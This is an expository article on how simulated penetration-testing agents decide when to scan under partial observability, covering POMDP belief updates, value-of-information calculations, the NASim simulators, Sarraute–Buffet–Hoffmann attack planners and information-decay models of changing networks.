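# Reconnaissance incentives in simulated network attacks under partial observability

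## Scanning as a decision under uncertainty

In a penetration test, security professionals attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The work is slow and skilled testers are scarce, so researchers have tried for years to automate it. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes one approach, in which someone builds a model of the network and a planning program generates attacks on the model. The industry has used such planners commercially since 2010. The early ones worked from a complete description of every machine, which a real attacker does not have.

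In later models, unlike earlier ones, the attacking program, or agent, starts without knowing what the machines run, and sometimes without knowing which machines exist. It can use some of its actions to find out. Its incentives explain why it does this, how much of the network it looks at, and why it sometimes looks at machines unrelated to its goal. Those incentives depend a good deal on how the simulation's designer wrote the rules.

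### A small model network

Most of these simulations share a vocabulary. A host is any machine on the network. A subnet is a group of hosts that can reach one another directly, and firewalls between subnets allow only some kinds of traffic. A scan is an action that returns information about a host or subnet without changing any host. An exploit is an action that can gain access to a host with the matching weakness, and the simulator represents it as a table entry with a target, a cost and a chance of success. A few hosts are sensitive, meaning that taking them over brings the main reward.

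Schwartz (2018) built the simulator NASim in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for each step is the value of any machine the agent has newly taken over, minus the cost of the action. This cost can represent time, money, skill or the noise that might alert a defender.

*Understanding Scenarios*, a page in the NASim manual, uses a network of five machines as its example. One server is alone in the "demilitarised zone" (DMZ), the only subnet that the Internet can reach. Another server is alone in a sensitive subnet, and three user machines share a third. The agent has three exploits, with costs from 1 to 3 and success chances from 0.6 to 1, and four kinds of scan, each with a cost of 1 or 2. The two sensitive hosts, the server in the sensitive subnet and one of the user machines, are worth 1,000 points each. Twenty pointless scans would subtract at most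 40 points from a possible 2,000, so an agent could scan wastefully and still get a nearly perfect score.

### Beliefs, and how a scan changes them

The standard model for step-by-step decisions with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, applied it to penetration testing in a model that they had first presented in 2011, and used SARSOP, an existing program for solving POMDPs, to work out the agent's plans. A POMDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, r, b₀⟩:

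- S is the set of possible true states, here every way the hosts might be configured together with the agent's current access to them.
- A is the set of actions: scans, exploits and, in some models, a stopping action by which the agent itself ends the attack.
- Ω is the set of observations the agent might receive.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′.
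- r(s, a) is the reward, with costs as negative numbers.
- b₀ is the initial belief.

A belief b assigns a probability to every state in S, given what the agent has done and seen. The agent never sees the state, so it has to choose its actions from the belief, and its aim is to make expected total reward as large as possible. Many models also multiply each later step's reward by a discount factor γ a little below 1. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

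b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of being in s′ before the agent looks at the result. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which that result was likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the result makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A scan changes nothing on the hosts, so for scans the sum equals the old probability b(s). If the scan is also never wrong, O is either 0 or 1, and the update sets the probability of states that do not fit the result to 0 and scales up the rest.

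Sarraute and colleagues illustrate this with a single machine that runs one of two operating systems. Under either system, a certain port may be closed, open with nothing useful behind it, open with a service that is not vulnerable, or open with a vulnerable service. That makes eight configurations, each with an initial probability of 1/8. Scanning the operating system rules out half of them and leaves four at 1/4 each. A port scan leaves six configurations at 1/6 each if the port is open, or two at 1/2 each if it is closed.

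Trying an exploit also provides information. Each exploit in this model works on exactly one of the eight configurations, so a failure rules that one out and leaves the other seven with a probability of 1/7 each. Before any scan, the exploit has a 1/8 chance of working. This rises to 1/4 if a scan shows that the target runs the right operating system, and to 1/3 if a scan also shows that the port is open.

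The example depends on where the model places the uncertainty. Sarraute and colleagues treat the machine's configuration as unknown and the exploit as deterministic, so repeating an exploit on the same machine always gives the same outcome. Schwartz describes an older alternative that leaves out configurations and gives every exploit a fixed success probability, which makes all machines look alike. In such a model, scan results can't change the odds of any exploit succeeding, so a sensible agent would never give up reward to scan.

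### What a scan is worth

Write V(b) for the expected future reward from belief b when the agent acts as well as possible, and b_o for the belief after a scan has returned result o. The value of information is

Σ_o Pr(o | b) V(b_o) − V(b)

which is the average prospect after seeing the result, minus the prospect without it. The price of the scan is not in the formula. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook on decision algorithms, keep the two apart, and an agent that wants to know whether to scan has to compare them. (With discounting there is a further small charge, since a scan delays everything after it by a step.)

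The value is zero whenever no result could change what the agent does next. Suppose the agent would follow the same plan after every possible result. The expected reward of a fixed plan is an average over states, weighted by the belief. The beliefs b_o, averaged by how likely each result is, equal the original belief b. The plan is therefore worth the same on average as it was before the scan, so the difference is zero. Kochenderfer and colleagues give a medical example in which a test result is worth nothing because the doctor will treat the patient whatever it shows.

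The value of information also can't be negative for an agent that acts optimally, because the agent can always ignore what it has seen. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *The Value of Information and Control*, add that an optimal policy often includes actions taken only to gather information. In their fire-alarm example, checking for smoke reduces utility by 20 units and has no direct benefit. It is still worth doing after a report of people leaving the building, because it helps the agent decide whether to call for help.

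Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, prove that information has non-negative value under an optimal policy, but show that it can have negative value under an imposed one. In their example, a regulator forces a manager to repair a structure once the probability of damage passes 35%, though the manager would otherwise wait until about 60%. Just below 35%, a free inspection makes the manager worse off by roughly 8% of the cost of a failure, because a bad reading might trigger a repair that the manager thinks premature. A simulated attacker that has learned by trial and error does not follow an optimal policy either, so if it has learned a poor response to some scan result, seeing that result can lower its score.

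*Belief-State Engine* (2026) includes an attack problem with six nodes, each equally likely at the start to be vulnerable or hardened. A scan comes back positive for 85% of vulnerable nodes and 10% of hardened ones. Each scan lowers the attacker's reward by 0.5, a successful exploit raises it by 20, and a failed exploit lowers it by 5.

With a single node, a single scan, no discounting and no penalty for dropping the node, exploiting without scanning has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If the agent scans first, a positive result raises the probability of vulnerability to about 0.89, and the exploit is then worth about 17.4. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.14, and the agent drops the node because the exploit would lose 1.4 on average. Positive results occur 47.5% of the time, so scanning first has an expected value of 8.25 before the 0.5 deducted for the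 scan. This is 0.75 more than exploiting blind, or a small net gain of 0.25 after the deduction. A scan that never erred would add 2.5 before the deduction.

The value of a scan depends on how likely the agent already thinks the node is to be vulnerable. Above 60%, exploiting the node is the better choice even after a negative result, so the scan is worth nothing. Below about 3%, dropping the node is better even after a positive result, so the scan is again worth nothing. Between these limits, the scan's value peaks at 3.0 when the probability is 20%, where exploiting and dropping the node are equally good. The scan is worth four times as much there as at 50%, where the agent is most uncertain about the node, because its value depends on how close the agent is to changing its decision. An agent that scans wherever it is most uncertain is therefore not choosing scans by their value.

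### Scan first, or try in turn?

A simpler calculation recurs throughout the subject. An agent has k exploits for a host. Exactly one works, and each is equally likely to be it. Each attempt carries a penalty of c_e, and a scan that reveals the working exploit carries a penalty of c_s.

If the agent tries the exploits in turn, it succeeds on the first, second, and so on up to the k-th attempt with equal probability. The average number of attempts is (1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2, so the average cost is c_e(k + 1)/2. If the agent scans first, it pays c_s + c_e. Scanning is cheaper when

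c_s < c_e(k − 1)/2

The right-hand side is the value of information in this problem. The reward for getting into the host cancels out because the agent gets in with or without the scan, and scanning only reduces the number of failed attempts.

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, deduct 1 point for a scan and 3 for an exploit in their simulator StochNASim, a descendant of NASim. With two equally likely candidate exploits, trying them in turn loses 4.5 points on average, while scanning first loses 4. Scanning first is worse with one candidate (4 points against 3) and much better with five (4 against an average of 9).

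The savings from different scans can also overlap. StochNASim has two operating systems and two services, with an exploit for each of the four pairings. Suppose a host matches exactly one pairing and all four are equally likely. An agent that tries exploits without scanning loses 7.5 points on average. Scanning for either the operating system or the services halves the number of possible pairings and lowers the average total loss to 5.5 points. Adding the other scan lowers it to 5. The first scan therefore saves 2 points, and the second saves only half a point. A modest increase in the scanning penalty would eliminate the second scan but not the first.

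Unreliable exploits strengthen the case for scanning first. In StochNASim, even the right exploit fails one time in ten. If a failure does not reveal its cause, the agent cannot rule out an exploit after one attempt and may have to try the whole list again. With a success chance of p, the saving from the scan grows from c_e(k − 1)/2 to c_e(k − 1)(1/2 + (1 − p)/p). For two exploits at p = 0.9, the averages are about 5.17 for trying in turn and 4.33 for scanning first, so the scan's net advantage rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

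V(b) here must be the value of continuing without the scan. If the agent could run the same scan a moment later, getting the result without scanning would save it only the scan's penalty of 1, whereas the scan's full value in the two-exploit case is 1.5. Li and Pozzi distinguish a "pessimistic" value, which assumes no such information will be available later, from an "optimistic" one, which assumes it always will be.

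### Three sources of scanning

So far, the agent has scanned because the result helps it reach its goal. A simulator's designer can give it two other reasons to scan, neither of which depends on the value of information.

A discovery reward rewards the agent for each new host it finds, whether or not the host helps it reach the target. In StochNASim, a successful subnet scan earns V_d × n minus the scan's cost, where n is the number of newly discovered hosts and V_d is the reward for each. If V_d is 1, the scan costs 1 and the agent expects to find three new hosts, its expected immediate reward is 2, even if none of those hosts leads to the target. Schwartz's original reward function had no such term, so every scan was an immediate loss that the agent had to recover through better attacks.

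The other is a discovery requirement, a rule that the agent cannot act on a host until it has discovered it. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), a faster relative of NASim, imposes one by removing every action aimed at an undiscovered host from the agent's available actions. An agent might be certain which machines lie in the next subnet, so that a scan has no information value, and still have to run it, because the simulator keeps a "discovered" flag for each host and only the scan can set it. Older versions of the problem do not force such scans. NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* acknowledges that the agent receives the address of every host through its list of actions, even when the simulator hides everything else.

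These incentives should lead agents to stop scanning at different points. An agent that scans only to inform its plan stops when no remaining scan result would change that plan. An agent that must discover hosts before acting on them scans until it has unlocked the ones it needs. An agent rewarded for discovery keeps scanning as long as the expected reward for new hosts exceeds the penalty for scanning, regardless of where the target is. All three can look the same in a log of actions, since a single subnet scan may inform the agent, unlock a host and earn a discovery reward. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one rule, keep the network fixed and see which scans disappear. For example, the experimenter could set V_d to zero or mark every host as discovered from the start.

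### The target path

We have to define what an agent needs to scan before we can say that it scans too much. The target path is the smallest set of hosts that an agent with full knowledge would have to touch to reach its goal. Off-path probing is scanning or taking over any host outside that set.

In the five-machine network from NASim's manual, the target path includes at least the DMZ server, through which any attack must enter, and the two sensitive machines. If the firewalls allow direct passage between these three hosts, the path contains no others, and any action against the other two user machines is off-path. If a firewall blocks the way, one of those two machines might become a necessary stepping stone, and probing it would then be on-path. If several hosts could serve equally well as the stepping stone, there is more than one smallest set of hosts, and an analyst has to decide beforehand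 how to count the alternatives.

Two built-in NASim functions come close to this definition. One returns the minimum number of hosts an attacker must traverse to reach all the sensitive ones. The other gives an upper bound on the score, assuming the agent exploits one host in each subnet it has to cross, plus the sensitive hosts. Both use the complete network description, which the agent never sees under partial observability. Identifying the target path, and therefore which probes were off it, also requires knowing the whole network.

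For that reason, off-path probing is not necessarily wasted effort. Suppose the agent has reached the user subnet and knows that one of the three machines there is valuable, but not which. It scans them one at a time until it knows, probing zero, one or two worthless machines, and one on average. An observer with the full map would mark each of those scans as off-path, although the agent had no better way to choose. We can therefore infer little about an agent's incentives from a count of its off-path probes unless we compare it with what an optimal agent would have done from the same initial belief.

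## A planner that scans only when the answer matters

Core Security, a company that makes penetration-testing software, had one of the early planners that needed a complete description of every machine. The company's product scanned the network first to produce that description. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (first published in 2012), Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) proposed a planner that chooses its own scans during the attack. They knew the older method firsthand, since Sarraute worked at Core Security and the product's planner was a variant of one Hoffmann had written.

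### Scanning everything first

Sarraute and colleagues described the usual routine in their 2011 paper. The tester lists all reachable machines and scans a standard set of ports on each one. (A port is a numbered channel through which a program accepts connections.) The tester then scans to identify the operating systems, and only after that tries exploits. Core Security's product followed much the same order. It ran a large set of scans, chose the configuration that looked most likely for each machine, and gave this as fact to the planner, which then considered only exploits.

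The three researchers objected that the routine's scans take time and generate network traffic, and that many of them check for weaknesses the attacker will never try to use. They also objected that the routine leaves some uncertainty. An operating-system scan, for instance, may return the same result for two different versions of Windows. A planner that treats the most likely configuration as certain cannot prepare for the others.

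Sarraute and other colleagues had already worked on the second objection, with a planner that gives each exploit a probability of success. In the conference talk *Decomposing the Network to perform Attack Planning under Uncertainty*, Sarraute (2012) explains how that planner orders its exploits. Suppose two independent exploits take times t₁ and t₂ and succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Starting with the first takes t₁ + (1 − p₁)t₂ on average, and starting with the second takes t₂ + (1 − p₂)t₁. Starting with the first is therefore faster on average when t₁/p₁ < t₂/p₂. For example, an exploit that takes 100 seconds and works 85% of the time should go before one that takes 8 seconds and works 5% of the time, since the ratios are about 118 and 160.

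This method is fast. *Automated Attack Planning*, Sarraute's doctoral thesis (2013), reports plans for networks of up to 1,000 machines. But the planner's actions don't include scans, and the tool still has to scan extensively beforehand to get realistic probabilities. The method also treats exploits as independent, so the failure of one never changes the odds of another.

*Automated planning for remote penetration testing* (2009) used POMDP techniques to plan tests with uncertain tools, both for gathering information and for attacking. Sarraute and colleagues were therefore probably wrong to believe, in 2011, that theirs was the first method to insert scans into an attack where they were useful.

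### What the planner knows

The planner in the 2011 and 2012 papers is given a description of which machines exist, how they connect and what traffic each firewall blocks. The authors thought this reasonable for a tool that the network's owner runs regularly, since the layout rarely changes and changes are easy to record. The description leaves out what each machine is running, because users maintain their own machines and may not have installed updates.

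A state records whether the attacker controls, can reach or cannot reach each machine. For machines the attacker does not control, the state also includes the software relevant to the available exploits. The attacker can scan for an operating system, scan a port, launch an exploit or terminate the attack. A few exploits in the 2012 version crash the target when they fail.

Because outcomes are deterministic, an optimal plan never repeats an action on the same target through the same firewall. (This depends on configurations staying fixed during the attack. In a network that changes, an old scan result can go out of date.)

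The reward for an action a that turns state s into s′ is

r(s, a, s′) = r_e(s, a, s′) + r_t(a) + r_d(a)

Here r_e is the value of the machine if an exploit has just succeeded and 0 otherwise, r_t is a negative number for the time the action takes, and r_d is a negative number for the risk of detection. In this model, the risk of detection only lowers the reward for each action; detection does not end the attack. Because r_e is always 0 for a scan, the immediate reward for scanning is always negative. Terminating gives a reward of 0, so the attacker should continue only while some plan has a positive expected value.

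The initial belief comes from the previous penetration test. The authors assume that the tester knew every configuration perfectly at that time, T days ago, and that the only uncertainty is about updates since then. They model each program's updates as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. In the 2011 version, a program can each day keep its current version, move to the next version or jump to the latest one. If v₀ is the list of probabilities for the versions at the last test and U is the matrix of daily update probabilities, the probabilities after T days are

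v_T = Uᵀ v₀

where the superscript T means that U is applied T times. The 2012 version adds the constraint that a program's version must be compatible with the software it depends on, starting with the operating system.

The value of scanning therefore depends on the time since the last test. At T = 0 the attacker already knows what every scan would show, so scanning has no value. Uncertainty then rises as more combinations of updates become possible, and eventually falls because nearly every program will have reached its latest version. In the 2011 experiments, the time the solver needs to find a plan rises and falls in the same way.

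### Two exploits and one protection mechanism

A small example from the 2012 paper shows how the planner decides when to stop. The attacker wants to take over one machine and has two exploits, A and B. Each targets a different program, which may be absent, present but not vulnerable, or vulnerable. Each program opens its own port if it is present. Both exploits fail if a certain protection mechanism is switched on.

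Each of the two programs has three possibilities and the protection has two, making 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Adding a state in which the attacker controls the machine and one in which the attack is over gives 20 states. The attacker has five actions: two exploits, two port scans and termination. Success earns 100 points, every action except termination subtracts 10, and there is no risk of detection.

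At the last test, 30 days ago, both programs were vulnerable and the protection was off. According to the update model, the protection is now on with a probability of more than 70%. Suppose the attacker finds that A's port is open. Exploit B then has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it has an expected value of

100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10

and is worthwhile. But suppose the attacker tries A first and it fails. Either A's program is not vulnerable or the protection is on, and the protection was already the likely state of affairs. The failure rules out every configuration in which A's program is vulnerable and the protection is off, including those in which B would also have worked. B's chance of success falls to about 5%, and its expected value is now

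100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5

Terminating is better, so the planner gives up.

The planner gives up without knowing whether B's program is installed. A scan of B's port could tell it, but the scan deducts 10 points, which is more than the information is worth. Even a scan that revealed with certainty whether B will work, which is more than a port scan reveals, would lead to a successful exploit only 5% of the time. Each success would gain 90 points after the deduction for the exploit, so the better scan would be worth 4.5 points on average, less than half of what it deducts.

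A perfect scan would not have been worthwhile at 20% either, if B were the only exploit left. Scanning first would give 0.2 × 90 = 18 points, compared with 10 for trying B directly, and that 8-point gain is smaller than the scan's 10-point penalty.

We can generalise this. Let p be the chance that the last remaining exploit works, R the reward for success and c the cost of trying. If p is below c/R, the attacker would otherwise give up, so a perfect scan is worth p(R − c). If p is above c/R, the attacker would otherwise try the exploit, and the scan is worth c(1 − p), the expected saving from avoiding a failed attempt. The two expressions meet at p = c/R, where the scan's value reaches its maximum of c(1 − c/R). This is always less than c. An attacker should therefore never scan to learn about a single remaining exploit if the scan costs as much as the exploit. It's better to try the exploit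 and see. (If a failed attempt could crash the machine or alert someone, the exploit would cost more than the scan and this result would no longer apply.)

### When one scan informs several exploits

A scan can be worthwhile if its result affects several exploits. The 2011 paper has an example with four exploits against one machine. Two use the same port, one against Windows and the other against Linux. The other two each use their own port, and neither works on Windows. The attacker thinks Windows is the most likely operating system.

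The standard routine scans all three ports, identifies the operating system and then attacks. The planner first scans only the shared port and, if it is open, immediately launches the Windows exploit. If that fails, it tries the Linux exploit through the same port. It scans another port only if both exploits fail. If either exploit works, the attack needs one scan, compared with at least four in the standard routine.

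Scanning the shared port is useful because, if the port is closed, the attacker avoids trying two exploits that cannot work. The operating-system scan is less useful. Windows is already the best guess, so the attacker would usually do the same thing without the scan. It would help only if the machine runs something else, and even then it would save just one or two failed attempts. According to the paper, this information does not justify the extra running time.

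In both examples the attacker starts out uncertain and leaves much of that uncertainty unresolved. Uncertainty alone does not make it map the machine, because each scan carries a penalty and earns no reward by itself. If an agent in another simulator maps widely, something besides uncertainty must explain it, such as a discovery reward, a discovery requirement or a badly learned strategy.

### From one machine to a network

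Solving the whole network as a single POMDP quickly becomes impossible. Even with the fewest possible details per machine, eight machines in the 2011 experiments produced 6,562 states and a 71-megabyte model file. The solver ran out of memory while reading it. Sarraute and colleagues therefore solved a POMDP for only one machine at a time in 2012, and combined the solutions using four levels of abstraction:

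1. **Network.** The algorithm divides the network into groups of subnets and arranges the groups as a tree, with the attacker's starting machine at the root. If every route to some part of the network passes through one subnet, the algorithm calculates the value of that part separately and adds it to the value of breaking into the gateway subnet.
2. **Group of subnets.** Within a group there may be several routes to a valuable subnet. The algorithm evaluates each route and keeps the best.
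3. **Subnet.** The attacker has to break into one machine through the firewall, after which it can attack the others directly. The algorithm considers each machine as the entry point and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.
4. **Machine.** The POMDP solver works out which scans and exploits to use on a single machine, given what breaking into it is worth.

The calculation starts at the valuable machines and works backwards. A machine with no value of its own becomes worth attacking if it gives access to something valuable. Otherwise it offers a reward of 0, and every scan or exploit aimed at it reduces the total reward, so the best policy is to terminate immediately, without even a port scan. On any single route, the planner therefore touches at most one machine with no value of its own in each subnet. This limit follows from how the algorithm assigns rewards, as the reported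 results don't include counts of scans or machines touched.

This restraint comes partly from the approximation. At the third level, the algorithm commits to one entry machine and does not try another if the attack fails. According to the paper, switching between machines can be better. For example, if one exploit is very likely to work, it may be better to try it on every machine in the subnet before trying anything else. An ideal attacker would then probe more machines than this planner does. Someone with the full map would count many of those probes as off-path, even though they can improve the attack.

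The algorithm's simplifications can only lower its estimate of what an attack is worth. So if the solver does not overestimate the value of attacking individual machines, the algorithm won't overestimate the value of attacking the whole network.

### How well the approximation worked

The algorithm was tested on a network structure that Core Security used for its industrial testing. Firewalls separate the network into an exposed area, a sensitive area and a user area. Out of every 40 machines, one is in the exposed area, one is in the sensitive area and 38 are in the user area. Only two machines carry a reward. One is in the sensitive area and is worth 9,000 points, and the other is in an outlying user subnet and is worth 5,000. Each port scan or exploit deducts 10 points, and each operating-system scan deducts 50. In the simulated scenario, the last test took place 50 days earlier.

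With these penalties, a planner would lose 5,000 points by identifying the operating system of each of 100 machines, as much as the smaller reward. In NASim's example network, by contrast, unnecessary scans deduct very little compared with the rewards.

The most valuable machine is worth 9,000 points, so a 10-point exploit is worth trying there if it has more than one chance in 900 of working. Unlike in the two-exploit example, the attacker will rarely give up early, so a scan mainly helps it avoid failed attempts. Ignoring crashes, a 50-point operating-system scan is worthwhile only if it saves more than five exploits or port scans on average.

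For small networks, the decomposed algorithm could be compared with a single POMDP covering the whole network. The quality of each attack policy was estimated from 2,000 simulated runs. The decomposed version lost 1.96% of the reward on average and 14.1% in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. The average loss rose with network size, from −1.14% for one machine to 4.37% for six. The negative figure reflects random variation between runs, which was almost as large as the difference being measured.

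The algorithm always finished in under 37 seconds, even with around 100 machines and 100 exploits. There is no exact solution to compare with at that size, so we don't know whether the loss continues to grow. Both planners in the comparison choose their scans according to what the results are worth, so the 1.96% loss comes from decomposing the problem and doesn't measure how much selective scanning saves.

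### What the tests leave open

Measuring that saving would require running the older method on the same networks. Sarraute and colleagues called the comparison an important open question and planned, as their next step, to compare their algorithm with a policy that scans extensively and then follows the classical plan for the most probable configuration. Schwartz, reviewing the work in 2018, still considered it uncertain whether the POMDP approach had performed better than classical planning. Core Security had little commercial reason to find out. Hoffmann said in slides for a 2015 talk that customers liked the existing product so much that the company was very reluctant to spend money on improving it.

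The case for selective scanning therefore rests on the model's logic and a few example policies. I see no reason in either to doubt that a planner can save scans, but nobody has measured how many it would save in a realistic network.

The tests also leave out host discovery, the search for machines on a network, because the planner already knows the network's layout. Every scan in the model determines what a machine is running. An outside attacker would also have to find the machines, so these results cover only part of reconnaissance.

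The model also assumes that updates on different machines are independent, so scanning one machine provides no information about any other. This removes a possible reason for off-path probing. In a real organisation, many machines may have the same setup. The 2011 paper acknowledges this and suggests building such dependencies into the initial belief. Scanning a worthless machine could then be useful, because it might change the odds of an exploit working on a valuable one. The four-level algorithm could not use that information, since it solves each machine separately.

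### Hoffmann's taxonomy of attack models

In 2015, Hoffmann classified models of simulated attack along two dimensions. One is how they represent the attacker's uncertainty. A model may include no uncertainty, treat the outcomes of actions as random, or treat the state of the network as hidden.

The other dimension is how attack actions interact. In the simplest models, each exploit is a hop from one machine to the next. In the middle group, the attacker can also collect other assets, such as passwords or installed software, but never loses them. The most general models also allow harmful side effects, such as crashing a machine. Combining the two dimensions gives nine classes. In the simplest class, which has no uncertainty, finding the best attack on a single target means finding the shortest path through a graph. The most complex class is a general POMDP.

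Whether an attacker has any decision to make about scanning depends on the first dimension:

| Form of uncertainty | Role of scanning | Chance that an exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| None (classical planning) | Takes place before planning, to fill in the configurations | Certain success or failure |
| Random outcomes (MDP) | Takes place before planning, to help estimate probabilities | Fixed throughout the attack |
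| Hidden state (POMDP) | The planner chooses scans during the attack | Changes with each informative result |

The middle row refers to a Markov decision process (MDP), which is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the state. To turn the POMDP into an MDP, Hoffmann drops the machines' configurations and fixes each exploit's probability of success. Scans would then reveal nothing, so they are no longer included as actions. Core Security already had suitable probabilities from statistics on how often each exploit worked against machines with similar scan results.

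This makes planning much easier, but the attacker can no longer learn. In the two-exploit example, suppose the model fixes B's chance of success at 20%. After A fails, the planner still values B at 10 points and tries it, although the attempt loses 5 points on average.

Retrying causes a bigger problem. If B fails, the model still gives it a 20% chance next time, so the planner keeps trying. Under the model, success takes five attempts on average, which uses 50 points and leaves a net gain of 50. But if the protection is on, B will never succeed. Hoffmann's solution is to allow each exploit only once per target. He also suggests keeping a limited record of what each failure reveals, so that the model can rule out other exploits that depend on the same property. This would restore some of the learning but would not give the planner a reason to scan.

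Hoffmann noted that the taxonomy left out non-deterministic planning, a possible compromise between classical planning and MDPs. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing* (2017), which he later wrote with Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, uses a related approach. A contingent plan branches according to what the attacker observes, so scans can again affect the attacker's next action.

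### The problem of the initial belief

A planner that scans only when the answer matters needs a good estimate of what it already knows. Hoffmann wrote in 2015 that how to obtain this initial belief was "still wide open". Ideally, the belief would represent what different kinds of real attackers know before they start. The 2011 and 2012 papers instead assume a tester with a perfect record of the previous test, and combine that record with hand-estimated update probabilities.

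Small errors in those probabilities can change the planner's behaviour. In the two-exploit example, B is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 10%. The planner gives up because A's failure lowers that chance to 5%. If the planner had started with a lower probability that the protection was on, B's chance of success might have stayed above 10% and the attack would have continued.

Hoffmann thought it promising to base the initial belief on the results of standard scanning scripts, much as Core Security's product did in its information-gathering phase. But this would bring back a fixed round of scanning before the attack, and the planner could choose only which further scans to make.

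The rewards are also hard to set, and Hoffmann warned that the results depend crucially on them. He preferred to give the attacker a fixed budget and have it maximise the probability of reaching its target. Unspent budget would have no value, so the attacker would lose nothing by scanning unless it might need those points later. In the two-exploit example, an attacker with 20 points left after A's failure could scan B's port and still have enough points to try B, whereas under the original reward function it would do neither.

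## Repeat scanning when information goes stale

The planner built by Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann never repeats a scan, because it assumes that machines stay the same during an attack. But real networks change, and *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes: machines come and go with employees, devices fail, and some defenders reconfigure the network on purpose. *LLM* (2026) describes a defence that periodically gives hosts new addresses so that an attacker's scan results go out of date.

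If a planner assumes that the network is static, then once it observes that a port is closed, it assigns a probability of 0 to the port being open. Bayes' rule can't raise that probability, so the planner has no incentive to rescan the port, even if the defender later opens it.

Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020), in *POMDP + Information-Decay*, set out to model an attacker that allows for such changes. The attacker faces three sources of uncertainty: it can't see how the network is configured, its tools sometimes fail, and the defender may alter the network. According to their conference poster, *Information Decay + POMDP*, earlier POMDP planners handled hidden configurations and unreliable tools but had no defender, while game-theoretic models had a defender and unreliable tools but no hidden configurations.

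### A defender reduced to one number

The most complete model is a partially observable stochastic game, in which attacker and defender plan against each other and neither sees everything. Schwartz and colleagues considered this too hard to solve in general, so they simplified the defender. An attacker notices a defender only through changes in the network, so their model needs just two kinds of defender action: analysis, which changes nothing, and active defence, which alters some property of the network. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) later computed an equilibrium for one partially observable stochastic game by using its special structure.

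At each step, the defender alters any given property with probability d, the information decay factor. The model treats the properties as independent and uses the same d for all of them. The average wait for a change is 1/d steps, or 20 steps if d is 0.05. For a property with m possible values, the rule is

T_d(s′ | s) = 1 − d if s′ = s, and d/(m − 1) for each other value s′

The one exception to this rule is that the defender can't alter a property in the same step that the attacker changes or observes it. Scanning the same port twice in a row is therefore still pointless, and a scan result is still certain to be correct when the attacker takes its next action. The result can go stale only once the attacker has done something else.

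Schwartz and colleagues call the attacker that plans with this rule D-PenTesting. Scans are as accurate as before and earn no reward, so any new incentive to scan comes from the belief. After t steps of decay, the probability that a property still has its last observed value is

1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1 − dm/(m − 1))^t

For moderate values of d, this probability falls from 1 towards 1/m, its value before any scan. The result of a failed exploit goes stale in the same way. The static planner rules out the exploit permanently, whereas D-PenTesting gradually raises the probability it assigns to the exploit now working.

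### When a second scan pays

Here is an illustration. A host has one of two configurations, each with its own exploit, and switches between them with a probability of 0.05 per step. An attempt costs 3 points and a scan costs 1. The attacker scanned the host t steps ago, so its confidence in the configuration it saw is

q = 1/2 + (0.9^t)/2

If the attacker tries the matching exploit first and the other one only if that fails, it loses 3 + 3(1 − q) points on average. If it scans again first, it loses 4. Scanning again is therefore better once the attacker's confidence, q, is below 2/3. Confidence falls from 67.4% at step 10 to 65.7% at step 11, so step 11 is the first at which the attacker should scan again. The gain at that step is only 0.03 points, and it can never exceed half a point, which is what a first scan of an unknown host would save.

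This assumes that the host stays put once the attacker returns to it. Suppose instead that it can switch between any two actions, with probability s. A fresh scan result may then be wrong by the time the attacker uses it. An attacker that knew the configuration one step ago succeeds with probability 1 − s, and each failure reveals the configuration again, so getting in costs it V = 3/(1 − s) points on average. Scanning first loses 1 + V, while trying the likelier exploit first loses 3 + (1 − q)V. Scanning is better when

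q < 2(1 − s)/3

| Chance of switching per step | Confidence below which a scan pays | First step at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 57 |
| 5% | 63% | 13 |
| 10% | 60% | 8 |
| 20% | 53% | 6 |
| 25% or more | None | Never |

As the network changes faster, the attacker at first rescans sooner. But at a 25% rate of change, the attacker no longer has an incentive to rescan, because trying an exploit immediately works at least as well. Repeat scanning is therefore most useful in networks that change at a moderate rate, because the old result is still good if the network never changes, and a new result is nearly as unreliable as the old one if it changes very fast.

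Decay also affects when an attacker should scan. If it maps every machine before attacking, as in the standard routine, its earliest results have had the most time to go stale when it needs them, so it's better to scan each machine shortly before attacking it. Decay alone therefore gives the attacker a reason to rescan machines on its target path, but no reason to scan machines elsewhere.

### Learning how fast the network changes

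D-PenTesting requires d as an input, but a real attacker would not know it. A second model, LD-PenTesting, treats d as another hidden part of the state. It divides the possible values of d into steps of size δ, which multiplies the number of states by 1/δ, and keeps a joint belief about d and the network's configuration. The attacker plans in this enlarged POMDP, so it learns about the defender only as far as this helps it break in.

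For example, suppose d is either 0.05 or 0.45 and the attacker thinks both equally likely. It scans a port, does something else for one step, and scans the port again. If the port has changed, the probability that d is 0.45 rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If it hasn't changed, the probability falls to about 37%. The second scan shows the attacker the port's current state and helps it decide how soon to scan again, a decision a static planner never has to consider.

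### Tests against different defenders

Schwartz and colleagues tested both models in two scenarios. One extends the single-machine problem from the 2012 planner, with the same penalties and 9,000 points for taking control. Here the attacker has no record of an earlier test and initially considers every configuration equally likely.

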